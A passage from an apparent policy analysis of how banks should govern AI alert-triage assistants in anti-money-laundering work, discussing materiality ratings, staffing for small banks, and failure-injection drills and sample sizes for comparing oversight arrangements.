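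A tool that tidies up meeting notes does not need all eight controls. Wraight reports that about 7 per cent of the systems in the UK survey were highly material. At that rate, a bank with 300 uses of AI would need the full set for about 21. The central team of six in the earlier example could test each one three times a year. But firms rate materiality themselves, and a bank might wrongly give a triage assistant a low rating because a person closes the alerts.

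Almost half the firms in the survey reported ten or fewer AI systems. A small bank may not have enough staff to give each role in the table to a different person, and the OCC tells its examiners to consider a bank's size and complexity. A small bank could combine most of the roles, as long as the person who counts the missed cases does not report to the owner. It could hire an outside reviewer to count them once or twice a year.

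### Evidence that would separate the arrangements

Comparing the results of banks that already use different arrangements would be a poor test. Banks with more money can afford both a clear structure and more investigators, so any better results might come from the extra investigators rather than the structure. The number of reports filed is also misleading, because it depends on how much crime passes through each bank.

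A better test would create the same failures at every bank. In a drill, each bank could load old alerts whose correct answers it knows into a copy of the assistant, then change the ranking, shorten a summary or hide some alerts behind a filter. The organisers would record how long staff take to notice, how long someone with authority takes to act, and how many suspicious cases the team misses in the meantime. The drill would also need some periods without failures, because people who suspend the assistant at every odd result would score well on speed while disrupting the work.

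Such a comparison needs many drills. Suppose banks notice half of the failures within ten days under one arrangement and 80 per cent under another. The formula used earlier to compare two screens gives about 36 drills per arrangement for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If each bank runs one drill for each of the five failures, the comparison needs at least eight banks per arrangement, or 24 for all three. Drills at the same bank are likely to have similar results, so the real number would be higher. This is beyond a single bank, but a supervisor or trade group could organise it.

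Researchers could also study banks that change their arrangement. If several banks appointed single owners in the same year, researchers could track the estimated share of suspicious cases each bank finds before and after the change, and compare the trend with that of similar banks that kept their existing arrangement. All the banks would have to sample unread alerts in the same way, and researchers would have to account for new software and staff.

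The results for each failure would be as informative as the average. If the reasoning in the five-failure table is right, validators should be quickest to deal with a changed ranking, and single owners should do best when overrides collapse or a screen hides old alerts. If banks with one owner did better on every failure by about the same margin, generally good management would be a likelier explanation than ownership. If banks where model risk management leads restored proper review as quickly as those with one owner, there would be little reason to prefer a single owner.
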